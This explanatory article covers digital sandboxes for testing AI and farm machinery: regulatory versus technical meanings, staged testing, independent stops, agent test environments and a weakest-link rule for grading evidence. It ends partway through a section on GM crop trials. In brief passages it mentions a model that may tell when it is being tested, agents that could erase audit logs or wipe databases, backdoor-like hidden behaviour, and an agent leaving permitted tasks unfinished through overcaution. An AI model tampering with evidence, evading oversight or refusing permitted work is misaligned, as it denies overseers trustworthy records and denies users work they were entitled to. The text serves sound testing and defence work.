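# Digital sandboxes for testing AI systems before deployment

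## What is a digital sandbox?

A digital sandbox is a bounded, monitored environment in which people test an AI system while limiting the harm it can do. It may be entirely virtual or include real machines and customers under close supervision. Developers use sandboxes to look for faults before release. Regulators use the same word for something different, which has caused much confusion.

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used a digital sandbox in December 2025, when they let Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, plan two drives for the Perseverance rover on Mars. Radio signals take about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer the rover in real time. Its drivers write a route as a series of waypoints, send it, and find out afterwards what happened. A bad route can end a mission. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never moved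 again. For the December drives, Claude generated the waypoints from orbital images and slope data. Before sending the commands to Mars, the engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Perseverance then drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later.

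The replica let the engineers check that the commands suited the rover's flight software and see where the rover would probably end up. This simulation was one of several grounds for sending the commands. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how the human drivers also compared the route with ground-level photographs that Claude had not received. The photographs showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided the route more finely there.

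### Where the word came from

In computer security, a sandbox confines an untrusted program. Large programs often load modules written by other developers, and a fault in one module can bring down the rest. Giving each module its own address space prevents this, but switching between address spaces slows down modules that work closely together. In *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993) kept all modules in one address space, confined the untrusted module to a logically separate portion of it, called a "fault domain", and altered the module's compiled code. Techniques of this kind insert checks before each memory access or jump to keep the module inside its domain.

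The term "sandbox" came into wide use before people agreed on what it meant. *A systematic analysis of the science of sandboxing* covers ten years of papers from five leading conferences. Of 101 candidate papers, 49 used the word and only 14 defined it clearly enough to classify. The analysis defines a sandbox as a mechanism that encloses software components and imposes a security policy on them. According to the analysis, sandboxes appeal to engineers because they can vet a small, simple mechanism instead of the large, opaque program inside it. For example, someone who opens a web page in a sandboxed browser doesn't find out whether the page is malicious, and doesn't need to. AI testers, by contrast, mostly use a sandbox to learn about the system inside it.

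Financial regulators borrowed the word "sandbox" from programmers, who use it for an enclosed test environment, according to *Sandboxes for AI* (2025), a survey by the think tank Datasphere Initiative. The regulators changed its meaning. *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), the plan published by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, describes a "safe space" where a business can test a new product without at once facing all the normal regulatory consequences. The FCA could grant a firm a restricted licence, waive particular rules, or promise in writing not to take enforcement action over the test. The tests involved real customers, and the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* describes testing "in a live market environment", which is roughly what a programmer's sandbox is meant to prevent. The OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025) also defines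 a sandbox by a temporary waiver or flexibility in the rules, and its definition does not mention technical isolation.

The FCA's 2015 plan also proposed the other kind, a "virtual sandbox". The industry would build it, and firms could use it to test products on public or shared data without entering the market. The FCA noted that this removed the risk to customers. The drawback it listed was that firms could not test there on consumers who were unaware of the test. Elsewhere in the plan, it warned that consumers' awareness of a test can distort the results. The word "sandbox" therefore referred to two nearly opposite arrangements from the start of its use in regulation.

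In 2022, researchers proposed digital sandboxes for farming that fell somewhere in between, as "hybrid cyber-physical spaces" where people could try software and machinery together under supervision. The EU's AI Act, enacted in 2024, has mixed the meanings further. It requires member states to set up AI regulatory sandboxes, an idea that *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) traces to financial technology. These legal programmes are also meant to help develop tools for testing accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

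*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) distinguishes technical sandboxes from regulatory ones. In its terms, a technical sandbox is a place for experiment and evaluation outside the formal legal framework, while a regulatory sandbox is part of that framework and may offer a company legal guidance without any technical testing. Later work does not always follow this distinction. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026) uses "digital sandboxing" for technical testing carried out inside a regulatory sandbox.

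Counts of sandboxes mean little because the term covers different kinds of projects. The Datasphere Initiative found 66 related to data, AI or technology as of January 2025, but its categories include "operational" sandboxes, whose main purpose is to give participants access to pooled data.

### Five overlapping kinds

Most of these uses fit the definition in *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026), which describes an AI sandbox as a controlled environment, simulated or supervised in the real world, for testing AI systems under bounded risk. The environment must have explicit means of isolating the system, monitoring it, intervening and keeping evidence. This requirement narrows the definition most, because it excludes any environment without a meaningful boundary or a record of what happened. The paper distinguishes five kinds of sandbox.

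A *simulation* puts the system in a world made of software. CARLA, for example, is a simulated town for self-driving software, where testers can rerun the same junction with different traffic or weather. It gives them sensor data, a record of each scenario, and the exact position of every object, which they couldn't get on a real street. The most common mistake is to assume that a system that does well in simulation will also do well on the road.

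A *digital twin*, such as JPL's replica of Perseverance described above, is a virtual model of a particular physical object, kept up to date with data from that object. This data lets operators replay past operation, test what-if scenarios and get warnings when the object's behavior diverges from the model. The data link can also give an attacker access.

In a *security range*, testers attack the system or deliberately break parts of it inside a contained network. They collect attack traces, captured network traffic and a record of how the system recovered. Even a detailed record of a break-in may not show whether the intruder could have caused physical damage, such as a burst pipe, if the range doesn't model the physical equipment.

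A *regulatory sandbox* produces approvals, test plans, written guidance, risk assessments and exit reports, which are evidence about the process. Singh and colleagues warn against treating participation as certification or as proof that anyone has validated the technology.

Finally, an *agent environment* is built for AI agents, which take a series of actions with tools or machines rather than only answering a question. WebArena, for instance, supplies working copies of web applications for an agent to operate. The evidence consists of logs of every tool the agent called, the state in which it left the environment, and whether it recovered from its errors. Mistakes in these environments tend to lack real consequences, since nobody loses money when an agent makes a mistaken purchase in a mock shop.

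Teams can combine these kinds freely. For example, a team might connect a simulator to a security range and a rack of real controllers, then use the combined system in a supervised pilot. Combining them can close a gap in the evidence, but commands or data might cross the boundary through each new connection. The regulatory sandbox doesn't quite fit the list because it is defined by supervision, while the other four are defined by what the environment contains, and a regulator could supervise tests in any of them.

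### How a sandbox differs from a benchmark

A benchmark fixes a set of tasks, a procedure and a way of scoring, so that people can compare systems. It does not need to isolate the system being tested. For example, a researcher can score an image classifier on ten thousand labelled photographs using an ordinary computer, because the classifier only returns labels. A sandbox sets a boundary around the system and provides the means to observe it, but leaves the tasks open. Testers may spend a week in a sandbox provoking a single strange failure and never produce a score.

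Sandboxes and benchmarks often occur together, which is why people confuse them. WebArena is a benchmark that sets tasks and measures success, but its self-hosted applications also keep the agent away from the real web. Regulators can also use benchmarks inside their own programmes. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* surveys tools for this purpose, including COMPL-AI, a set of benchmarks derived from a technical reading of the AI Act. Singh and colleagues argue that a benchmark score alone cannot provide evidence of safety in deployment or of behaviour outside the benchmark's fixed procedure.

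### The order of the stages

Testing usually moves from cheap, closed settings to expensive, open ones. At each step, testers measure something they had previously assumed. The order below follows Singh and colleagues.

| Stage | Assumption it relaxes | Evidence it adds | Risk or gap it brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test | None yet; inputs and scoring are fixed | Error rates | Effects of the system's own actions stay untested |
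| Simulation | That the system's actions do not change what it meets next | Records of how a situation unfolds | Errors in the model of the world |
| Real software in simulation | That a development version behaves like the software to be shipped | Faults in how the parts fit together | Leaks into connected networks |
| Real hardware in simulation (a hardware-in-the-loop test) | That real devices respond as simulated ones do | Timing, and responses to faults | Physical damage |
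| Field trial | That the simulated surroundings match the real ones | Records of interventions and incidents | Direct harm and loss of privacy |
| Monitoring in use | That conditions will stay as they were | Signs of drift | Lasting exposure of data, and repairs that come too late |

The move from simulated to real hardware deserves the most care. If a blocked message queue delays a command to a simulated robot arm, the delay spoils some data, but with a real arm the late command reaches a powered motor. An emergency stop sent through the same queue will also be late, so testers need a way to cut the power that does not depend on the software under test.

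Later stages of testing do not replace earlier ones, so a simulation is still useful after a successful field trial. If two software processes occasionally collide and nobody logs the collision, a field trial may show only that the machine stopped. A simulation that testers can repeat exactly is better for finding the cause, though it cannot show how fast a physical relay opens.

### Three purposes

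People want a sandbox to limit harm, make a system's behaviour observable, and support a decision to deploy the system. A sandbox can do one of these well and another badly.

The original purpose of a sandbox is to limit harm, which doesn't require understanding the system being tested. A robot that exists only in a simulator cannot hurt anyone, but if the simulator doesn't record the forces at the gripper, testers may watch the robot drop a glass a hundred times without learning why. Harm can also be limited without technical isolation. One of the FCA's 2015 examples was an automated adviser offered to a small number of consumers, with human advisers reviewing each recommendation before any transaction went through. This protects the customers and shows how the algorithm compares with a professional, but it gives no direct evidence of what would happen without the reviewers.

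A sandbox can also allow good observation even if its boundary is untested. Singh and colleagues consider an agent that scores well on tasks in a mock environment, with every step logged. They rate the test's observability as strong, but give it the lowest rating on their scale as evidence that the agent would be safe with someone's real accounts, because it did not show that permission controls would hold there.

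Supporting a decision to deploy is the most demanding purpose, because the decision concerns conditions outside the sandbox. Another of their worked examples is an attack detector tested on SWaT, a physical water-treatment testbed with real controllers. Containment and observation are strong there, and the detector may catch every attack in the tests. But a different waterworks has a different layout and different entry points for attackers, so they rate the case for relying on the detector there as weak.

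Developers of general-purpose models face the same difficulty across a far wider range of uses. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, which describes how it tested the model. Six days later, it expanded the passage on the limits of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI wrote that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and advised weighing it against the failures that remained, the limits of its monitoring, and signs that the model could tell when it was being tested.

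## How is a sandboxed test built, and what can be concluded from it?

A sandbox result means little without a description of the test. Singh and colleagues describe a sandbox by eight components, which they illustrate with a warehouse robot that has a real gripper and a simulated warehouse. The table below compares this robot with an invented machine, an autonomous sprayer for apple orchards. The sprayer drives itself between the rows, finds the foliage with cameras and opens its nozzles as it passes. In the test, it stands in a shed with its wheels on rollers while its computer receives images of a simulated orchard. The computer, pump and valves are real, so this is a hardware-in-the-loop test.

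| Component | Warehouse robot | Invented orchard sprayer |
|---|---|---|
| System under test (U) | The deployed controller | The driving and spraying software, on the computer that customers will get |
| Environment (E) | A model of the warehouse, a real gripper and a contained load | A simulated orchard, with a real pump, valves and nozzles |
| Boundary (B) | A separate network and a guarded work cell | A network with no outside connection, and a fenced bay |
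| Controllable inputs (C) | Positions of objects, added delays | Light, wind, the position of a person, late or lost messages |
| Measurement (M) | Contact force, time of each command | Valve position, wheel speed, water flow, time of each command |
| Means of intervention (I) | A safety relay that trips when contact exceeds the permitted limits | A relay that cuts power to the pump and wheels |
| Preserved records (A) | Traces, controller version, gripper calibration | Traces, software version, scenario files, flow-meter calibration |
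| Residual risk (R) | Human contact that the model omits, untested combinations of delays | Drifting spray, mud, people in unusual postures, untested combinations of faults |

The last two rows are easy to neglect. Singh and colleagues point out that one missing calibration file can make a complete record of contact forces useless for a claim about safe contact. Similarly, a zero reading from the sprayer's flow meters may mean that the valve closed or that the meter stuck, and nobody can tell which without the calibration record. The team also has to write down the residual risk, which is whatever could still go wrong despite the controls, and a blank entry there would be a bad sign.

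### From the claim to the decision

Building a sandboxed test starts with the deployment claim, the statement about real use that the result will have to support. The sprayer's fictional manufacturer wants to claim that the machine can work unsupervised in a commercial apple orchard without spraying or hitting anyone. In a shed, the team can only observe something narrower, for example that the machine shut its valves and stopped at least three metres short of every simulated person.

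Singh and colleagues separate sandbox results from claims about deployment by writing results in a fixed form. The testers name the sandbox, the interventions and the method of measurement, then state the property they observed, the scenarios in which they observed it, and how uncertain the result is. They make a claim about deployment only as far as a list of stated assumptions justifies it. For the sprayer, these assumptions would include that the synthetic images resemble what its cameras see outdoors, and that the valves close as fast with pesticide as with water.

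The team next builds the environment. Because the claim concerns people among trees, the simulated orchard needs people half hidden behind leaves. Scenery that is good enough for finding foliage may not be good enough for finding people behind it. Singh and colleagues ask for separate validation of every channel a claim depends on, since a convincing picture is not evidence that the simulated forces or delays are accurate. The team should therefore compare its synthetic images with photographs from real orchards, and time the valves separately. Suppose it times the valves but skips the photographs because it is short of time.

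Before switching anything on, the team limits what the machine can reach. The sprayer normally downloads weather forecasts and uploads spraying records, so in the shed a local server replaces both services. The sprayer's passwords work only on test accounts and expire after the test. Even when all the machinery is simulated, real software can provide a way out of the test, such as a password left on the host computer. The team also replaces the pesticide with water and puts up a fence to keep people away from the rollers.

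Then the team chooses scenarios. Six kinds of light, ten positions for a person, five wind speeds and four message delays make 1,200 combinations, and the team has time to run 300. It picks half of the 300 because they look dangerous, such as a person behind a trunk in low sun, and draws the rest at random. The result covers only these 300 combinations, and only what the scenario generator can produce. If every simulated person is an upright adult, no number of runs will include a picker kneeling in the grass.

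The team must also choose which faults to introduce. It freezes a camera image, feeds the controller an old position and delays its commands. Testers can end up choosing faults that are easy to produce and leaving out more realistic ones. For example, unplugging a cable is easy, but an attacker who wanted to misdirect the sprayer would more likely send it a false position.

Nobody changes the software or the simulator during the runs, because an update to the simulator could look like an improvement in the sprayer. Afterwards the team keeps the scenarios, the versions and settings of all equipment, the traces of what happened, independent measurements to check those traces against, the fault scripts, and the approvals. It also keeps the failed and rejected runs. Singh and colleagues warn that an exit report containing only authentic traces can still mislead if someone has left out the scenarios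 that failed.

In the invented test all 300 runs go well, and the manufacturer has to decide what it may now say about the sprayer.

### Why the stop must not depend on the system it stops

A stop that runs through the system under test can fail just when testers need it. Suppose the sprayer's computer freezes in one run out of 1,000, and a separate stop relay fails one time in 1,000 when used. If the two failures are unrelated, both happen in about one run in a million. If the stop command instead has to pass through the computer, the stop fails every time the computer freezes, or once in 1,000 runs.

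The relay therefore needs its own wiring and power, and it needs testing under load. Singh and colleagues want testers to send the machine outdated and delayed commands, time the relay's response, and check that a restart does not return control to the software unnoticed. The record of a stop should show what triggered it, how long the relay took, and the final state of the moving parts. At two metres per second, the sprayer travels another metre if the relay takes half a second. The hoses may also stay pressurised after the pump loses power, so the valves should spring shut when the electricity fails.

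Whatever triggers the stop must also be independent of the cameras. The manufacturer might add a laser scanner that halts the machine when anything the size of a person comes near. Safety may then no longer depend on the cameras recognising people, provided the scanner is separate from them. If spray mist can coat the scanner and the cameras together, one fault can still disable both. The manufacturer also needs evidence about the scanner itself, including how often it misses someone.

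Testers can stop a software agent by ending its process from outside and revoking its credentials. A stop button inside the agent's own program may not work if the program stops responding, just as a stop command may not work on a frozen computer. Even an external stop can't recall an email that has already been sent, which is one reason testers use imitation mail servers.

### Test environments for software agents

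A sandbox for a software agent has the same eight components but hardly any machinery. Its environment is websites, tools and files, and its boundary is mostly network rules and credentials. Three early designs set the pattern. WebArena had six web applications. ToolSandbox supplied tools whose state changes as the agent uses them. ToolEmu had a language model write the replies that real tools would have given.

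*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, November 2026), the closest successor to WebArena, hosts 20 applications modelled on familiar services such as Slack, Dropbox and Airbnb. Each runs in a container, a sealed-off package of software, and comes filled with made-up documents, messages and users. The program resets the container before every task. The original WebArena carried changes over, so a file that an agent deleted in one task could be missing in the next. The best agents, Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, completed 62.3% of the 300 tasks. On tasks involving more than one application, they completed 52.1% and 55.2%.

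These copies imitate how the services work, but Kerboua and colleagues do not claim that the copies' data or features match the originals. Live websites would be more realistic, but they change from day to day, so nobody could repeat the test exactly.

Testing whether an agent refuses at the right moment requires a different design. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DEPUTYBENCH*, built miniature companies out of five to seven containers, with mail and services such as finance and customer records. The tasks come in pairs. In one pair, a supervisor asks the agent to approve a payment of 86,400. The limit is 100,000, but a notice lowers it to 50,000. The agent should refuse in the version where the notice is already in force, and approve the payment in the version where it takes effect later.

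Zhao and Lin removed one of the company's checks from each environment so that a forbidden payment would go through. A working check would have blocked the payment and hidden the agent's mistake. The test is therefore a good measure of the agent's judgement, but it provides no evidence about a company's controls.

Across twelve models, the agents avoided the forbidden action in 88.0% of runs and got both versions of a pair right in 79.1%. GPT 6 Astra avoided it in 99.1% of runs but left 15.8% of the permitted tasks unfinished, which a test made only of forbidden requests would have missed. Zhao and Lin had to exclude 174 of 13,500 runs because the agent asked for verification and the sandbox had no scripted answer, whereas someone in a real company might have replied.

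The agents in these miniature companies cannot reach the service that collects the audit log because, as with the sprayer's relay, an agent that could edit the log could erase the evidence against it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends tamper-evident logs at every stage of an agent's work.

#### Imitation tools

Some tools are too dangerous to leave connected, so testers replace them with local imitations. *HarnessRisk* (2026) describes runs with made-up credentials and mock email and payment services. After each run, the test program exports the agent's tool calls, the changes to its files, the state of the mock services and the network traffic. In *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), the imitations give fixed replies and record the agent's requests, so if an agent tries to wipe a database, testers can see the attempt and no damage is done. In *SeClaw* (2026), the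 test program finally destroys the container so that nothing left in it can affect the next run.

*Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) compares several ways to build a sandbox. Real services are the most faithful, but the easily available ones often let an agent only read data, and the complex ones are hard to set up. Replicas in ordinary code behave the same way every time but usually take a lot of engineering. Language models can imitate almost any tool with little setup, as in ToolEmu, but they hallucinate, and their responses become inconsistent with earlier changes.

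*CM2* (2026) calls simulating tools with a language model the dominant approach for extending agent training to new tools, and cites work in which powerful models imitated tools faithfully. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that models can do this. It gave seven models the state of an environment, the code of a tool and a call to that tool, then asked for the tool's reply and the resulting changes. The models were almost always right when nothing was supposed to change, but produced the correct new state in only 8.5% to 17.5% of cases when three to six items had to change.

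The error often did not show in the reply. For four of the seven models, at least half of the failures with three or more changes came with a reply that was exactly correct. An agent in such a sandbox could read that a transfer had gone through when the simulated account had not changed. The test was strict, since the models ran without extended reasoning and some answers included timestamps that no model could have predicted. Even so, ordinary code looks like the safer choice for any test that judges an agent by what it did to the data.

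The code that simulates tools also needs checking. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares 14 simulated tools with the real ones in Lark, a workplace app, over 50 recorded interactions. Half of these were failures, which matters because testers tend to imitate success first. For each interaction, the researchers put the simulator into the same state as the real tool. A simulation based on the documentation alone gave generic error messages where the real server returned specific codes. An agent that uses the error code to decide what to do next could therefore behave differently in the simulation than with the real server.

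#### Faults and scoring

Most of these environments have a network that never fails. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) placed a program between the agent and the websites to delay pages, return server errors or add pop-ups. An agent running on GPT-4o completed 12.4% of WebArena tasks normally and 3.7% when the network failed. It mostly gave up, and its average attempt fell from 12.6 steps to about three. Advising it to refresh the page raised its success rate to 7.1%. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the numbers are dated, but the method is still useful because it adds faults without changing the agent or the sandbox.

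Scoring programs can also make errors. Zhao and Lin tested theirs on 284 cases written to expose its errors, and it scored 178 correctly. After they made it check for harm in both versions of each task, it scored 266 correctly. *WebArena Verified*, an audit of all 812 original WebArena tasks, replaced loose text matching with stricter comparisons and, where a task changes data, with checks of the application's state. For the one agent tested, this reduced the number of successes wrongly marked as failures by about 11%.

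Tests can become partly unusable even after they are repaired. *Web$hell* (2026) covers only 789 of the 812 repaired tasks because the researchers could not download a collection of Wikipedia pages that the other 23 require.

### The weakest-link rule

Singh and colleagues propose a rule for deciding what can be concluded from a result like the sprayer's 300 clean runs. They distinguish fifteen kinds of evidence, from the realism of the sensors to the records of approval, and grade each one against a particular claim. *Strong* evidence requires documented measurements that a reviewer can inspect. *Moderate* evidence is plausible and documented but not fully validated. *Weak* evidence is partial or indirect, and *Absent* means there is none. A fifth label, *Unclear*, counts as Absent when a decision has to be made. Singh and colleagues avoid numerical grades because these would imply a precision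 that the evidence rarely has.

Let Rel(D) be the set of all kinds of evidence whose failure would by itself defeat the argument for a deployment claim D, and let e(d) be the grade of one of them. The support for the claim is at most the lowest grade in the set:

L(D) = min e(d), for d in Rel(D)

For the invented sprayer, the claim is still that it can work unsupervised in a commercial orchard without spraying or hitting anyone. A reviewer might grade the evidence like this:

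| Evidence the claim needs | What the invented team has | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Complete, time-stamped records of every run | Strong |
| Containment | A separate relay, tested under load | Strong |
| Timing | Delays measured on the real computer at full load | Strong |
| Realism of the machinery | Valves timed with water; braking on wet grass only simulated | Moderate |
| Faults and attacks | Several faults, tried one at a time | Moderate |
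| Realism of sensing and surroundings | Synthetic images that nobody has compared with an orchard | Weak |
| Transfer to real use | No matching runs outdoors | Absent |

The support for the claim is Absent despite 300 successes, and another 10,000 simulated runs would not change that. Matching runs in an orchard might raise the grade for transfer to Moderate, but the support would then rise only to Weak because the synthetic images would still limit it. When two kinds of evidence tie for the lowest grade, both have to improve before the support does.

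The team could instead claim only that in the 300 recorded runs, the controller shut the valves and stopped the rollers before the machine would have reached the simulated person. This claim needs good records and timing but no evidence from an orchard, and its support could be graded Strong. The narrower claim must actually leave out what the team cannot show. Singh and colleagues do not allow anyone to drop a kind of evidence just because its grade is inconvenient.

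### Four worked cases

Singh and colleagues apply the rule to four set-ups from the research literature, including the attack detector and the web agent described earlier. They ran no new experiments, and their grades apply to the configurations they describe.

The first example is software that drives well in CARLA, the simulated town. This result shows that the recorded version of the software handled the scenarios in the suite. Testers' control over the traffic and weather is Strong, and the realism of the sensors and surroundings is Moderate. But timing and transfer are Weak, because nobody in this example has measured the delays on the car's own hardware or compared the results with real streets. The claim that the software would be safe in a city is therefore also Weak. A developer who also wants to use the suite to check future versions needs evidence that others can rerun it, and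 that grade is only Moderate if some map files or version numbers are missing.

Testing the attack detector on SWaT shows how it behaved at the recorded plant against the recorded attacks, provided those attacks were labelled correctly. The test is only weak evidence that the detector would protect a different waterworks.

The web agent, tested in WebArena and ToolSandbox, fares worst. Support for the claim that it is safe with real accounts is Absent, because there is no evidence about permission controls. The tests support the narrower claim that the agent completed its tasks with the powers it had in the sandbox. A perfect score in Zhao and Lin's miniature companies would be good evidence of the agent's judgement, but it would not fill this gap, because those environments lack some of the permission controls.

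The last case is a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Part of the evidence comes from SIMPLER, a method that runs the same control programs on matching real and simulated tasks and checks whether the programs rank in the same order in both. This raises transfer to Moderate for ordinary tasks, a rating none of the other three cases reaches. The evidence supports comparing control programs on ordinary tasks, under the conditions of the paired tests. The claim that the arm could work safely beside people is still Weak, because the test did not validate contact forces or the delay between seeing and moving, and did not try objects that might trigger hidden behaviour planted in the model.

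### How far to trust the rule

In all four cases the rule shows what to measure next, which is probably its best use. It works less well for judging how safe a system is.

It doesn't give a probability of harm, since two claims can both be Weak while one system is a thousand times more dangerous than the other. Statistics can supply a probability, but it is often discouraging. If 300 independent runs produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and a machine that failed to stop for one person in a hundred would be unfit for any orchard. The calculation also assumes that the runs are a random sample of real use, but the sprayer's team chose half of its scenarios by hand.

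The grades are judgements, and because the lowest one sets the overall result, a single disputed grade can decide it. One reviewer might grade the sprayer's untested images Weak, while another, with the CARLA case in mind, grades them Moderate. This disagreement makes no difference while transfer is Absent, but it would decide the result after a successful field comparison.

The choice of what to grade matters just as much, because removing an item from the set of graded items can raise the minimum grade but never lower it. A manufacturer therefore has a reason to keep the set short. Singh and colleagues require testers to derive the set from the hazards and the applicable standards, and to justify it. They accept that testers must still use some judgement where no standard settles the question.

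Taking the minimum also loses information. A claim with one Weak item gets the same result as a claim with six, though the first may be much closer to adequate. Singh and colleagues therefore keep the full set of grades next to the result, and anyone given only the result has good reason to ask for the grades.

Strong grades throughout would not prove that the evidence is sufficient, because failures can combine. Suppose the sprayer must shut its valves within half a second of a person coming into view. Low sun delays recognition by 0.3 seconds, and a busy network delays the command by 0.4 seconds. The sprayer passes when each delay is tested separately, but takes 0.7 seconds when both occur. Testers in the shed will discover this only if they try both conditions together.

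## Why were digital sandboxes proposed for farming?

In *Responsible artificial intelligence in agriculture requires systemic understanding of risks and externalities*, Tzachor, Devare and colleagues (2022) proposed that farm AI start out in digital sandboxes. Three of the five researchers worked at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and two at CGIAR, a global consortium of agricultural research institutes. They expected AI to help farmers diagnose plant disease, forecast yields and apply chemicals more precisely. But earlier farm technologies that raised harvests had also polluted water, eroded soil and eliminated jobs. The researchers blamed a failure to anticipate these effects, and they wanted developers to look for AI's effects before it spread.

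### The risks they had in mind

Some of the risks come from poor data. Researchers have studied wheat, rice and maize for decades but have paid much less attention to cassava, sorghum and quinoa, which matter more to the poorest farmers. Typical datasets also contain little about Indigenous methods such as silvopasture, in which animals graze among trees. Much of the existing data is hard to find or comes in incompatible formats. A program trained on such data may give a cassava grower bad advice, and Tzachor and colleagues fear that growers will then lose trust in digital advisers.

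Developers can also give a program too narrow a goal. If they reward it only for yield, its training won't discourage harm to soil or wildlife, and the pursuit of yield has already caused pollution, new pest problems and a loss of biodiversity. The program may also fail to account for who does the work. More than 98 million children work in farming, fishing, forestry and livestock, and such a program could help to keep them there.

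The paper discusses this narrowness together with unequal adoption of AI. Small-scale farmers run about 475 million of the world's 570 million farms, and many have poor internet access. Large commercial farms can afford new machinery first, so AI may widen the gap between them and smallholders. Smallholders who do adopt AI may become tied to a proprietary system they don't fully understand.

Other risks arise when many farms use the same technology. Tzachor and colleagues expect commercial farms to depend on a few machine-learning platforms, which would let an attacker harm them all from a central point. They name TensorFlow and PyTorch, but these are programming libraries for building models and do not themselves control tractors. A machinery maker's update server would be a more direct target. Still, the threat was real. In 2021, cyberattacks hit JBS, the world's largest meat processor,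 and NEW Cooperative, which provides feed grain for 11 million American farm animals.

Accidents could spread in a similar way. In the paper's example, large areas grow a single genetic variety of a crop, and the same algorithms water, fertilise and inspect all of it. An error in the model or badly calibrated sensors lead to too much fertiliser, which damages the microbes in the soil, and crops may then fail over a large area. Growing identical plants increases the risk because they are likely to respond in the same way.

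Sharing an algorithm doesn't necessarily make mistakes more common, but it makes farms more likely to make them at the same time. Suppose each of 1,000 farms has a one in 100 chance of over-fertilising in a given year. If the farms err independently, about ten over-fertilise in a typical year, and all 1,000 almost never do so together. If they all follow one algorithm with the same chance of error, the average is still ten farms a year, but all 1,000 over-fertilise in the same year, about once a century. Good harvests on neighbouring farms can make up for ten failures, which is impossible when every farm fails.

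### What they proposed

Tzachor and colleagues want developers, farmers and others to work together in the hybrid test spaces described earlier. Different spaces would simulate crop farming, ranching, aquaculture and horticulture. They name two existing examples, Hands Free Hectare at Harper Adams University in Britain and the AI Lab at Makerere University in Uganda.

They also propose having friendly hackers attack the machines to find weaknesses. The people running the tests would remove identifying details from records of failed deployments and share the records with other developers. Governments could temporarily exempt the sandboxes from some rules while they worked out permanent ones. They could also set aside public farmland as monitored test sites, especially in countries where new farm technologies need approval. A product would start at a low-risk site and move in stages to places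 with stricter regulation, and the results would inform its wider use.

The proposal combines a technical sandbox with a regulatory one. According to the paper, sandboxes that report failures "would ensure" that experimental systems, such as automatic pest control, are precise, safe and secure, but no test can guarantee this.

Sandboxes are only a small part of their plan. They also want cooperatives through which farmers control their own data, citizens' juries, a legal way to halt high-risk technologies, and anthropologists and ecologists in AI laboratories. So they do not expect a sandbox to deal with every risk they list, but they don't say which ones it would. The table below is an attempt to sort them.

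| Risk | What a sandbox could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data | Bad advice on cassava or mixed planting, if the site grows them | Crops and methods that the site leaves out |
| Damage from chasing yield | Excess fertiliser within a season, and soil decline if the test lasts for years | Loss of wildlife across a region |
| Child labour and exploitation | Whether the software takes any account of labour | Who works on real farms, and on what terms |
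| Exclusion of smallholders | Whether the system works on a small plot with a poor connection | Whether smallholders can afford it or want it |
| Dependence on one supplier | Whether farmers can move their data elsewhere | What the supplier charges once they depend on it |
| Farm consolidation | Almost nothing | Sales of land over many years |
| Cyberattack | Weaknesses in a machine and its connections | Weaknesses in the supplier's own servers, unless the test includes them |
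| One faulty algorithm on many farms | The fault, if the test triggers it | The combined effect on rivers and food supply |
| Fast chain reactions between systems | Some of them, if several makers' systems run together | Those that involve a system nobody brought |

Cyberattacks are the risk best suited to a sandbox, because hackers can try to take over a tractor in a fenced field without needing a long season or a large area. A faulty algorithm is harder to test. If it makes its mistake in one year out of 100, running it on a single field for three seasons has about a 3% chance of revealing the mistake. Testers would do better to deliberately feed it false sensor readings and unusual weather. The strongest argument for the proposal is that such tests might find an error that would ruin 1,000 farms before it reaches them.

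The same reasoning doesn't work for consolidation, because the technology may cause it by working well. Suppose an autonomous harvester has no faults and passes every test in the sandbox, but is too expensive for a five-hectare farm. Large farms buy it, their costs fall, and some of their smaller neighbours sell up. A developer could use the test results to estimate how large a farm must be for the machine to pay for itself. That would be useful, but an economist would still have to work out what happens to smaller farms.

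### What the proposal leaves open

The proposal has no pass criteria. If a weeding robot finished its season in the sandbox with two crushed irrigation pipes and one near miss, there would be no rule for deciding whether it should move to the next stage. The proposal also doesn't specify how closely a site must resemble the farms where the machine will work. Public land in one district has one set of soils and one climate, so tests there would be poor evidence of how the machine would perform on farms with different ones.

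The cost of testing matters most for the farmers the proposal is meant to protect. A company hoping to sell to large maize farms has a reason to pay for a test. Testing advice for smallholders who grow several crops together requires many varied sites, and it is less clear who would pay for those other than governments or donors.

It is also unclear who decides whether a test has succeeded. In the fullest version of the plan, a government owns the land, suspends the rules and then approves the product, so it may be reluctant to call its own test a failure. Even sharing failures anonymously could be difficult. If only one company is testing a strawberry-picking robot, removing its name from the record does little to hide its identity.

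### The precedent of genetically modified crops

Tzachor and colleagues briefly point to biotechnology as a precedent, where biosafety rules govern research on genetically modified (GM) organisms, but they discuss no particular trial. A new GM plant typically moves from the laboratory to a greenhouse, then to small plots, and finally to whole fields. Two well-documented cases from the early 2000s show what happened when such crops were grown on a larger scale.

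#### Britain's Farm Scale Evaluations

By the late 1990s, several GM crops that tolerate weedkiller had passed most of the regulatory steps required for commercial growing in Britain (Firbank, Heard and colleagues, 2003, *An introduction to the Farm-Scale Evaluations of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops*). Farmers can spray such crops with a weedkiller that destroys almost every other plant in the field. Ecologists feared this would remove the weeds that feed insects and farmland birds.

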